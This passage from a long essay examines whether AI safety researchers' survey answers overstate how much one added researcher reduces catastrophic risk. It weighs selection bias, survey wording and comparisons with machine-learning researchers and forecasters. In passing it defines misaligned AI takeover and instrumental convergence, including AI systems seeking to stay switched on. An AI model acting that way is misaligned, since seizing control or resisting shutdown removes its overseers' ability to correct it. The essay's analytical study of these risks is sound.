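Research might also do harm by making a dangerous system just safe enough to release. *When is AI safety research harmful?* observes that developers may accept more risk than is good for society but still have a limit. Suppose a company will release a system only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent. If research reduces the chance from 12 to 9 percent, the company releases a system it would otherwise have held back, and the risk from that system rises from zero to 9 percent. But if the company or a rival would have released a similar system at 12 percent anyway, the research has done good.

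Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, includes bad regulation, political polarization and a false sense of security among the possible harms of AI safety work. He also notes that AI safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who tends to think such work has worse than 51-to-49 odds of doing good rather than harm. Schmied puts the chance that the field has done more good than harm so far at "maybe 60%" but says he lacks a properly considered view.

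An estimate is very unstable when the odds of reducing rather than adding risk are this close to even. In the per-doubling example, an added researcher averts 13 microdooms if a doubling is certain to remove 5 percent of the risk. If it has a 60 percent chance of removing 5 percent and a 40 percent chance of adding 5 percent, the figure falls to 2.6. With odds of 51 to 49 it is 0.26, and with 49 to 51 it is −0.26. Someone who says 60 percent when the evidence supports 51 therefore overvalues a researcher tenfold. Karnofsky thinks people will always tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are.

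People therefore give lower estimates of the field's value if they take the possibility of harm seriously than if they neglect it. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally disagreed that people should avoid safety work that might advance AI capabilities. They may have thought the danger was small or the benefits were worth it.

The geometric mean, the usual way of averaging these estimates, makes matters worse because it can't include negative numbers. Suppose 40 people say that a researcher averts 13 microdooms and ten say that a researcher adds 13. The arithmetic mean is 7.8, but if the organizers drop the negative answers to calculate a geometric mean, they get 13.

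### The people who are missing

Most people who think safety research is hopeless probably never join the field, and some who come to think so after joining leave. Suppose ten researchers estimate 33 microdooms and ten estimate 1, for a geometric mean of 5.7. If eight of the pessimists quit, the geometric mean of the remaining estimates rises to 18, although nobody has changed their mind.

People also leave because they think the problem is nearly solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If he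 still considers the problem as tractable as before, he would now value an added researcher about a seventh as much.

If optimists and pessimists both leave, the average estimate of baseline risk among those who remain may hardly change. Their estimates of marginal risk reduction will still be too high, because both groups that left thought more research would achieve little. A survey that found insiders' estimates of baseline risk reasonable would not detect this bias.

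Changing jobs within the field can have a similar effect. If a MIRI researcher moves to policy because technical work looks hopeless, a survey of everyone in AI safety will still include their low estimate, but a survey of technical researchers won't.

### Which way the net bias runs

If insiders correctly judge the field's size and how replaceable its researchers are, they overvalue an added researcher when they overstate baseline risk by a larger factor than they understate tractability. This is likely when people join and stay because they expect their work to have a large effect, since selection then favors people whose estimates of risk and tractability have a high product. Ignoring the harm the work might do raises the estimate further.

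Insiders can undervalue their field if fear of AI leads them to join regardless of what they think of research, and also makes them too pessimistic about how much research can help. The value of research depends on the baseline risk multiplied by tractability, the share of that risk research can remove. If the true risk is 20 percent, insiders can overstate it at most fivefold, because no estimate can exceed 100 percent, but they can understate tractability by any factor. Insiders who put the risk at 80 percent overstate it fourfold, so they undervalue research if they put tractability at less than a quarter of its true value. This bias affects a survey only if discouraged researchers stay in the field and respond.

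When both kinds of people join, the direction of the bias depends on how many of each there are and how wrong they are about tractability, and nobody has measured either. Even for baseline risk alone, the direction of the correction is uncertain. In an online forum debate about how much weight to give safety researchers' risk estimates, one participant pointed out that readers should lower these estimates if people join the field because random error made their estimates high. But if some people are better at noticing warning signs and the risk is high, they will join early and be more accurate than the public. Tractability estimates raise the same doubt, since an insider with a low estimate may be discouraged or may know about failures that outsiders haven't seen.

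An upward bias still seems more likely, because it requires only that people prefer work they expect to matter, whereas a downward bias requires many people to spend their careers on research they wrongly consider nearly useless. Some people do continue work they have little hope for. MIRI kept funding technical research after losing most of its hope in it, although it moved its main effort elsewhere.

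## What safety researchers have said in surveys

No published survey of AI safety researchers appears to have asked how much one more researcher would lower the risk of catastrophe. Organizers have asked how large the risk is, which kinds of work need more money and how much would be lost if research falls short. Estimating one more researcher's effect from those answers requires assumptions, especially about how quickly the benefit of additional research declines as the field grows.

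### The 2026 summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk. In February 2026, the organizers surveyed the people due to attend that year's meeting. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

The organizers asked whether, "on the current margin," the community should direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human wishes, averaged −0.14. AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI, averaged +0.78.

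Respondents could also pick up to three of 14 fields as most in need of significantly more resources. Only 15 percent of the 58 who answered chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had picked three fields at random, about 21 percent would have chosen each one. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations.

If safety researchers simply promoted technical work, it should have ranked higher. But leaders who work on policy may have been promoting their own field, and the organizers didn't report answers by occupation. The ranking also doesn't measure how much any of the work is worth. Someone who thinks a technical researcher averts 13 microdooms and a policy researcher averts 20 would choose policy, and so would someone who thinks the figures are 0.01 and 0.02.

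The mean of −0.14 is too close to zero to be very informative. If the answers had a standard deviation of one point, which is a guess, chance alone would typically move the mean of 59 answers by 0.13. The mean also combines groups that disagreed. People who thought AGI had at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 leaned toward spending more on work to prevent misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward spending less.

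One critic pointed out that the question was ambiguous. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed total budget, so that more for one risk meant less for another, while others may have asked for more of everything. Suppose all 59 wanted a larger total budget in which misaligned takeover got more money than before but a smaller share. If 30 of them answered +1 because the amount rose and 29 answered −1 because the share fell, the mean would be 0.02, and the community would look evenly split even though everyone agreed.

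The same critic argued that the organizers invited people partly because they shared certain views, gave them memos by prominent members of that group, polled them, and presented the result as what leaders in the field think. Several widely read memos argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, the risk that later scored highest in the poll. The critic guessed that the invited group represents about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

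An organizer accepted that the guests were selected in this way but thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied. Many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them, though the organizer didn't have full data on this. The organizers highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and attendees voted heavily for memos on the risks from AI that does what its owners want. The votes are a weak defense, because a like-minded audience would also vote for memos it agreed with. Recording when each person opened the memos and answered the survey would have shown how much the reading mattered.

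Another commenter listed five groups outside the one the critic had described, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. More guests from MIRI would probably have raised the score for misaligned takeover, but they might not have raised the score for technical research, since MIRI has moved its main effort to policy.

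In their memos, attendees broadly agreed that the field is short of talent rather than money, a claim that could help them get money for hiring. The claim also fits an upward bias, since it implies that a good recruit is hard to replace. But the shortage may not be of junior technical researchers. One respondent thought it much more important to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organizations, and complained that most existing fellowships work as internship programs for AI companies.

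The median respondent put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 percent. Using 25 percent as the baseline risk in the per-doubling example raises the value of an added researcher from 13 to 16 microdooms. The organizers warned that the respondents were self-selected.

### The 2025 research priorities

Technical researchers had been more encouraging about technical work a year earlier, when O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked them to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of important papers in those areas, and 53 answered. Each respondent chose the categories that matched their expertise and then rated areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

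- Importance: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both scales. O'Brien and colleagues called this broad optimism a strong signal for funders. But each respondent rated only about five areas, and someone who considers half of all areas promising has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one promising area among five random ones. The result is therefore compatible with respondents thinking that half of the areas they knew best were poor investments.

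The tractability statement is about added money, so it is more relevant to marginal value than a question about total risk. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for ten researchers for two years. But "significant" progress could mean solving 1 percent of a problem or half of it. The importance statement is about what would happen if researchers solved the whole problem, and 100 deaths are far from an existential catastrophe. A respondent could strongly agree with both statements and still think the ten researchers would avert no microdooms.

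O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings for importance and tractability to get a "promise" score. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow came first, although only three people had rated its importance and four its tractability. Monitoring AI agents came fourth, with nine ratings on each measure. Tests for dangerous abilities made up much of the rest of the top ten. Of the 31 respondents who favored areas concerned with anticipating dangerous abilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent, another answer that could help to attract money.

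Respondents were anonymous, so the organizers couldn't check whether people had favored their own areas. Only specialists rated each area, so the raters knew the subject but were more likely to have this bias. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that using specialists for every area would make the bias similar across areas. That could keep the ranking fair, but all the ratings would still be too high, which matters more for judging the value of the field.

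A future survey could test anonymously whether safety researchers favor their own areas. Respondents could say which areas they work in or receive money for, then rate those areas and a few neighboring ones chosen at random. If specialists consistently rated their own areas higher than researchers in neighboring areas did, the cause could be bias or better information. The gap would give an upper limit on favoritism, provided that the researchers in neighboring areas didn't undervalue the specialists' areas.

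### Bensinger's 2021 survey

In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger tried to measure how much the future would lose from too little technical research. He invited about 117 people, and 44 answered. The invitees worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI (his own employer), OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford or the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI.

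His research question was how likely the future is to be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because humanity didn't do enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20 percent and the mean was about 30. His alignment question was about the same loss of value, but caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answer was 30 percent and the mean was about 40.

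For the research question, Bensinger asked respondents to compare the expected future with one where humanity makes a huge effort. His example was 10,000 top researchers working together for 200 years, or 2 million researcher-years, before anyone builds AGI. The median respondent therefore saw a 20 percent chance of a loss that this much work would prevent.

The value of the next researcher-year depends on how those 20 percentage points are spread over the 2 million researcher-years. If every researcher-year helps equally, each averts 0.1 microdooms. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of total effort, and the field will put in 11,000 researcher-years anyway (1,100 people for ten years), the next researcher-year averts 0.2 ÷ (ln(2,000,000 ÷ 11,000) × 11,000), or about 3.5 microdooms. If research achieves nothing until the effort is enormous, the next researcher-year averts almost no risk.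 An answer of 20 percent is consistent with all three possibilities.

The five respondents from MIRI gave a mean answer of 70 percent to the research question, five months after one of MIRI's leaders wrote that the organization's own research push had largely failed. They could believe without contradiction that a vast effort would save the future and that one more researcher would barely matter.

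The table shows mean answers calculated from the anonymized responses. It leaves out one person who gave ranges instead of single numbers.

| Group | People | Research question | Alignment question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 27% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% |
| No employer given | 16 | 33% | 45% |
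| Technical researchers only | 26 | 34% | 42% |
| Strategy researchers only | 10 | 19% | 32% |

OpenAI's respondents gave the lowest numbers, as one would expect if company employees prefer to think the danger is manageable. But there were only six of them, and people who thought the danger was extreme may have avoided the company or left it. Among the 27 respondents who named an employer, the mean on the research question is 28 percent with MIRI's five included and 19 percent without them. The results of such a small survey therefore depend a lot on which organizations take part.

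Technical researchers gave higher answers than strategy researchers on the research question, which might suggest a bias toward their own kind of work. Dividing a person's answer on the research question by their answer on the alignment question roughly estimates the share of the danger they think technical research could remove. The median is 83 percent for technical researchers and 82 percent for strategy researchers. The technical researchers saw more danger, but they thought a huge research effort could remove about the same share of it. With only ten strategy researchers, the comparison can't rule out a moderate difference, and it can't detect a bias that both groups share.

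Bensinger had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability of more than 10 percent to a claim similar to his research question. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of these employers, 11 (58 percent) did. He concluded that the field had probably changed since he first made the prediction in 2017, and that he should have hedged more when he repeated it. But five of the other eight answered exactly 10 percent, so his prediction would have been correct, with 16 of 19, if he had said "at least 10 percent."

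Many respondents said their numbers were unstable. One wrote that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could move their answers by tens of percentage points. The respondent who gave ranges answered 10 to 50 percent on the research question and 10 to 90 percent on the alignment question, and thought such numbers were unhelpful to people trying to solve the problem directly. Bensinger warned that some respondents may have known he considered the risk high and adjusted their answers to his view.

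### A world without the safety community

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett seem to have come closest to asking about the field's effect on risk, in an August 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They invited 135 researchers, and 75 answered. They mainly wanted to find out which kinds of AI catastrophe researchers considered most likely, and said they hadn't meant to collect views on possible remedies.

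The survey's organizers also asked respondents for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and then for the probability if people aligned with effective altruism or two related movements contributed no further work or money to AI safety and governance. One organizer later reported the answers in an online discussion. Without those contributions, the mean estimate rose from 23 to 32 percent and the median from 10 to 25 percent.

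On average, respondents thought the community's future work would lower the risk by nine percentage points. If that work consists of 1,100 people working for 20 years, each researcher-year averts an average of about 4 microdooms. An additional researcher-year would avert less if returns diminish. The difference between the medians is 15 points, but it may not match what a typical respondent believed.

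This result fits an upward bias better than most results do. Respondents were judging the importance of their own community, and their mean answers imply that its future work will remove more than a quarter of the risk. The organizers had also told them to assume no other important changes, which may have discouraged them from considering what outsiders would do if the community stopped. Ignoring those outsiders makes an estimate too high for the same reason that ignoring replaceability does. Still, the respondents could have been right about the community's importance, and nothing else in the survey tests whether they were.

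The median of 10 percent for total AI risk is a third of the median on Bensinger's alignment question nine months later, although the 2020 question covered more kinds of catastrophe. One possible reason is that only one of the 43 people who named an employer in 2020 worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in 2021. Another is that respondents in 2020 had to pick from a list with 14 options below 10 percent and only two above 90 percent, which Bensinger thought made low answers seem more normal. If so, a survey's format could change insiders' estimates as much as some of the biases it is meant to reveal.

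### Hope and pessimism among alignment researchers

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research itself, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024 and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums, so there was no fixed list of invitees and no response rate. It promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Respondents said how much they agreed with statements about the field.

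The safety researchers surveyed generally didn't think that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives. In an open letter, AE Studio says fewer than one in ten thought today's methods would succeed and calls the respondents "top alignment researchers." But about 60 percent of them had been in the field for less than two years, and only 18 percent led or helped lead an alignment organization.

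This pessimism doesn't show how valuable another researcher would be, since respondents may have thought that the field has too few people or that the problem is nearly intractable. AE Studio, which wants to work on neglected approaches, took the answers as a reason to pursue them. More than 60 percent of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which is consistent with either explanation.

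Respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. If researchers adjust their estimates toward what they think their colleagues believe, this misperception would make them undervalue the field. Few other survey results suggest a downward bias. But in the same survey, people who led alignment organizations described themselves as unusually optimistic in general, which could raise their estimates of what research can achieve.

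When asked which research directions were promising, respondents favored interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and tests of AI systems. AE Studio suspected that they favored these directions because progress in them is easier to measure and brings more prestige. Respondents to the 2025 survey also favored tests. This agreement may reflect good judgment, or both surveys may have reached many people who already worked on tests.

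### What employers say a hire is worth

80,000 Hours has asked employers how much a hire is worth to them. Employers may find it easier to answer in money than in microdooms, but converting their answers to microdooms requires knowing what they think money can achieve.

Suppose an AI safety organization says it would give up $1 million in donations to keep a researcher for a year. At the rate for global health charities used earlier, $1 million is worth 0.025 microdooms. But the organization would presumably have spent the money on other safety work. If it thinks $1 million of that work averts one microdoom, it values the researcher at one microdoom, or 40 times as much.

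An organization that overvalues all safety work tenfold would still name the same price, because it would overvalue both the researcher and whatever else it could buy with the money. Employers' answers can therefore show whether they would rather have people or money, but not whether they misjudge the value of the field as a whole.

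## Machine-learning researchers and forecasters as comparison groups

Bias in a survey of insiders is hard to detect without answers from people who don't depend on the field. Two such groups are machine-learning researchers, who understand how AI systems work, and superforecasters, who have forecast accurately on other subjects. Survey organizers have questioned both groups repeatedly, mostly about when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. They have seldom asked what safety research achieves, and when they have, their questions were vague.

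### Whether safety research deserves more priority

AI Impacts, which tried to measure selection in AI forecasts, ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked whether research on reducing the risks of AI should get more or less priority. In 2016, 47 percent of respondents wanted it to get more. In 2022 and 2023 about 70 percent did, and a third chose "much more," over twice the share in 2016.

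Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar figure, 68 percent, in a survey of 524 researchers in the autumn of 2019. They defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what the operator intends. A researcher could want more of this work, for example to help self-driving cars recognize pedestrians in the rain, without having thought about catastrophe. The 2016 definition covered only work aimed mainly at reducing risks, beyond what ordinary improvements to AI would achieve, and Zhang and colleagues warned that the change in definition might explain part of the rise from 47 percent. It can't explain the rise in AI Impacts' own surveys, which kept almost the same questions.

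An answer of "more" is very weak evidence of how much a researcher achieves. At the earlier rate of $40 million per microdoom, a researcher who costs $500,000 a year needs to avert only 0.0125 microdooms a year to do as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. A respondent who uses that standard should answer "more" whether they think the true figure is 0.02 or 20. Respondents also didn't have to say what should get less priority in exchange.

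AI Impacts came closer to measuring marginal value when it asked about the alignment problem as described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a capable system given a badly specified goal may pursue it in ways nobody wanted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, 41 percent of respondents called this a very important problem and another 13 percent called it one of the most important in the field. But when asked how valuable it is to work on the problem today, respondents didn't generally rate it above other problems in AI. In 2016, 63 percent had rated such work less valuable than work on other problems, and about 8 percent had rated it more valuable.

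These answers can be consistent. One blogger, in *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition*, thought it "crazy" not to place alignment among the field's most important problems. A reader replied with a maxim that a problem is important only if "you have a reasonable attack" on it. Respondents may have thought the baseline risk was substantial but tractability was low. Or they may have expected later researchers to do the work better because they will be able to study more advanced systems. The question doesn't separate these reasons, and it compares alignment with other AI research rather than with other ways of helping people. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases could think alignment research extremely valuable and still rank it below work on better models.

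The same reader pointed out that more safety work could do harm if people used it to lobby for bad laws. A respondent who worries about this might ask for less safety research even if they think the technical work succeeds.

### The 2026 results on risk

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was now 18.3 percent. When the organizers pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

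Using the machine-learning researchers' median of 10 percent as the baseline risk in the per-doubling example gives 6.6 microdooms per added researcher. Using 25 percent, the median among leaders at the 2026 summit, gives 16, only 2.5 times as much. The safety and governance researchers surveyed in 2020 also had a median of 10 percent, though the questions and dates differ, so the match may be partly luck. Still, if machine-learning researchers and people in the safety field disagree strongly about the value of a safety researcher, most of the disagreement probably comes from tractability, which nobody seems to have asked machine-learning researchers to estimate.

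Their estimates on other subjects depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, the median date for a 50 percent chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When the organizers asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. In 2023 the gap was even larger, more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If answers can shift by decades when a question asks about occupations instead of tasks, a single question about tractability wouldn't be reliable either.

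Very small probabilities are also hard to measure in surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X." The survey's organizers doubt that this undermines their own results. They argue that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001 percent and wants to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5.

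That defense works for the risk of extinction, but not for the effect of one added safety researcher, which is measured in microdooms, or units of 0.0001 percent. A machine-learning researcher who answered 1 percent would be claiming 10,000 microdooms, and one who answered 0 would be claiming none. Organizers would do better to ask what share of the risk doubling the field would remove, because the answer could plausibly be a whole-number percentage.

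### What machine-learning researchers know

People who train AI models for a living have seen which methods work outside the laboratory and how much progress extra staff bring, both of which bear on tractability. But many know little about the safety research they would be judging.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine-learning experience, including about ten safety researchers. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The share was 58 percent for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they can't easily check themselves. It was 63 percent for instrumental convergence, the prediction that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on.

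In Field's survey, the respondents who worried least about catastrophe were also the least familiar with safety concepts such as instrumental convergence. Field concluded that safety researchers need to explain their basic concepts better. That assumes people are unworried because they haven't heard the arguments, but some may have heard a little, found it unconvincing and stopped reading. The terms also come from the safety community's own writing, so the test partly measures contact with that community. An engineer who has spent years fixing unreliable models may know a lot about how AI systems fail without knowing these terms. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning.

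The survey included one statement about the value of safety work. The table compares responses to that statement with responses to one about risk, both on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

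The groups were far apart on risk but close together on safety work, and people in industry most firmly rejected the second statement, that safety work wastes time. Outsiders who think insiders exaggerate the danger therefore don't necessarily think safety research is a waste of time. The averages are all consistent with only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry having answered, so chance could easily account for the differences on the second statement. That statement is also a weak test, because someone can reject it and still believe that the next researcher will achieve almost nothing.

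In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 10.3 percent of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave a median risk of 5 percent, the same as the whole group. AI Impacts uses this to argue that worried people didn't drive the result, and it is good evidence for that. But many of the answers came from people who had at most discussed the question a few times, so their estimates can't add much expertise to the debate.

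Field also had respondents read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rate their beliefs before and after. The same design could test whether ignorance lowers outsiders' opinion of safety research. Half of a group of machine-learning researchers could read an account of what the field has tried, including its failures, before everyone in the group rated its tractability. If those who read the account gave estimates closer to the insiders' than the rest did, lack of information would explain part of the gap.

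### Their own reasons to be wrong

Machine-learning researchers chose their field too. People who expect AI to do a lot of good are more likely to spend their careers building it, and they have the same reasons as anyone else to want their work to be beneficial.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that 4,260 AI researchers were much more optimistic about AI than the British public. Among the researchers, 87 percent thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57 percent of the public. Fewer than 1 percent of the researchers said that AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the public. The researchers may know more about what AI can do. But they also have more to lose if governments restrict it, and the two groups agreed much more closely about which harms to expect.

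These motives may bias opinions of safety research in either direction. A professor who competes with safety researchers for students may want to play down their work. Another may see the "safety" label as a new way to get grants for the reliability work they already do, and so call for more safety research. The nuclear researchers who recommended more spending on their own field had a similar interest.

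Some of the respondents are also insiders. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 15 percent said they were very familiar with AI safety, which the questionnaire defined as having worked on it. Even if all of them wanted AI safety to get more priority, so did 62 percent of the other respondents. Removing insiders therefore makes little difference to this result, at least under this broad definition.

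The people who run the surveys have views of their own. AI Impacts concentrates on existential risk, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2019 survey. AI Impacts replies that such work is easy to fund, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that it spends much of the money paying respondents in order to reduce bias. O'Donovan and colleagues belong to a department that studies science and society. They recommend that policymakers and researchers work on the risks the public already cares about instead of speculating about future ones, advice that would favor research like their own.

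Their method produced a very different picture of what AI researchers think. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 percent. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. They object to asking researchers for probabilities because this treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain those researchers are.

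In AI Impacts' survey five months later, half the respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. It would be odd to believe sincerely in a 10 percent chance of extinction and worry most about misinformation, though someone can do both if they worry most about the harm that seems closest or most certain. Many who answered the probability question may have given a number only because they were asked, and that number may have little influence on what they think people should work on. If so, multiplying it by a guess at tractability wouldn't give their real opinion of safety research.

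### Who answers, and what it takes to ask them

Most machine-learning researchers ignore invitations to surveys. The table covers four surveys for which the payment is known.

| Survey | People invited | Share in the results | Payment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 | 31% | None offered | A few minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 3,030 | 17% | 1 in 10 chance of $250 | 17 minutes |
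| AI Impacts, 2023 | About 20,000 | 15% | $50 | About 15 minutes |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 4% | None | Not given |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts gives their rate as 4 percent, which fits the number of answers the team analyzed. AI Impacts' own 2024 survey and Field's survey each got only 10 percent. Paying people seems to raise response rates, but these surveys also differed in length and in whom they invited, so the table doesn't show by how much.

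Critics of AI Impacts worry that people who fear AI are more willing to answer its surveys. The organizers reply that their invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress," and that 95 percent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. If the subject of extinction put people off, more of them should have dropped out on reaching those questions. In 2022 the organizers sent invitations under different names and logos, including MIRI's, and found no systematic effect on response rates, though they say these were not careful experiments.

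A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, estimated that if worried people were three times as likely to respond as others, a survey finding that 40 percent were worried would mean the true share was about 20 percent. The commenter thought selection that strong was implausible for a survey about progress in AI.

The same correction applies to the question about priority. If researchers who want more safety research were twice as likely to respond, the 70 percent in the survey would correspond to 54 percent of everyone invited. If they were three times as likely, it would be 44 percent. Selection would therefore have to be strong to turn a minority into a majority. With a 15 percent response rate and no assumptions about the people who didn't answer, the share of everyone invited could be anywhere from 10.5 to 95.5 percent.

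Some survey organizers have looked up details such as gender and workplace for people who didn't answer and compared them with those who did, but these details don't reveal opinions. At least two teams also asked people who hadn't answered for their reasons or views. In 2024 AI Impacts gave tens of thousands of such people a link for explaining why they had declined, and 12 used it. Two of the 12 said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One expected calls to slow AI down, and the other expected long-term risks to get attention at the expense of other problems.

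*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had made a more determined attempt to check for nonresponse bias. It surveyed four groups about the arrival and effects of AI that can do most jobs as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 nonrespondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email, explaining that their answers would help to reveal bias. Three responded, and all three expected such AI earlier than the average for their group. Müller and Bostrom therefore found no sign that skeptics had been less likely to respond, though they stressed that the sample was tiny.

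Three answers from people who hadn't replied at first can't rule out much. If 40 percent of that group considered the subject nonsense, a random sample of three would include none of them 22 percent of the time. People with that opinion are also the least likely to answer a reminder. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, refused to take part because he thought "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided" and considered the questionnaire biased.

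In Müller and Bostrom's survey of four groups, those that knew the organizers responded more often and were more worried. At two conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted, 65 and 49 percent of participants responded, and on average they gave a 24 and an 18 percent chance that human-level AI would be extremely bad for humanity. Among the most cited AI authors, 29 percent responded, and their average was 8 percent. In a Greek professional association, 10 percent responded, and their average was 6 percent. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, rather than the number who responded, lowers the overall average from 18 to about 12 percent.

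That correction adjusts only for differences between groups. Within each group, people who didn't respond might be more or less worried than those who did. In the 2019 survey, respondents had fewer influential papers than nonrespondents and were more likely to work at universities. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 survey also included too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. These people know the most advanced systems best, and probably earn too much for a $50 payment to persuade them to respond.

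At that rate, paying 2,000 machine-learning researchers to answer a few questions about tractability would cost $100,000. But 15 minutes is barely enough time to explain what the safety field does, let alone for respondents to form a considered view of what doubling it would achieve.

### What forecasters add

Most superforecasters have no special knowledge of AI and no job that depends on its being dangerous. They also have practice with small probabilities.

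The best-known comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. For about four months, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in various risks made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. This barely narrowed the gap between their median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, which were 0.38 percent for the superforecasters and 3 percent for the specialists.

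The institute then brought together a smaller group of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics for about eight weeks. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent, and neither group moved far toward the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might narrow their disagreement, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

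In the per-doubling example, a baseline risk of 20 percent gives 13 microdooms per added researcher, and a risk of 0.12 percent gives 0.08. This comparison assumes both groups would accept 5 percent for tractability, though the skeptics might put it higher.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Skeptics who expect the danger centuries from now have another reason to put a low value on a safety researcher today, because later generations would have time to do the same work with better knowledge of the systems involved.

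By 2025 some of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been settled, and the institute checked the forecasts. Neither group had been clearly more accurate overall, and people who forecast well in the short term were not consistently more or less worried about the long term. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent. Two AI companies announced such results that July.

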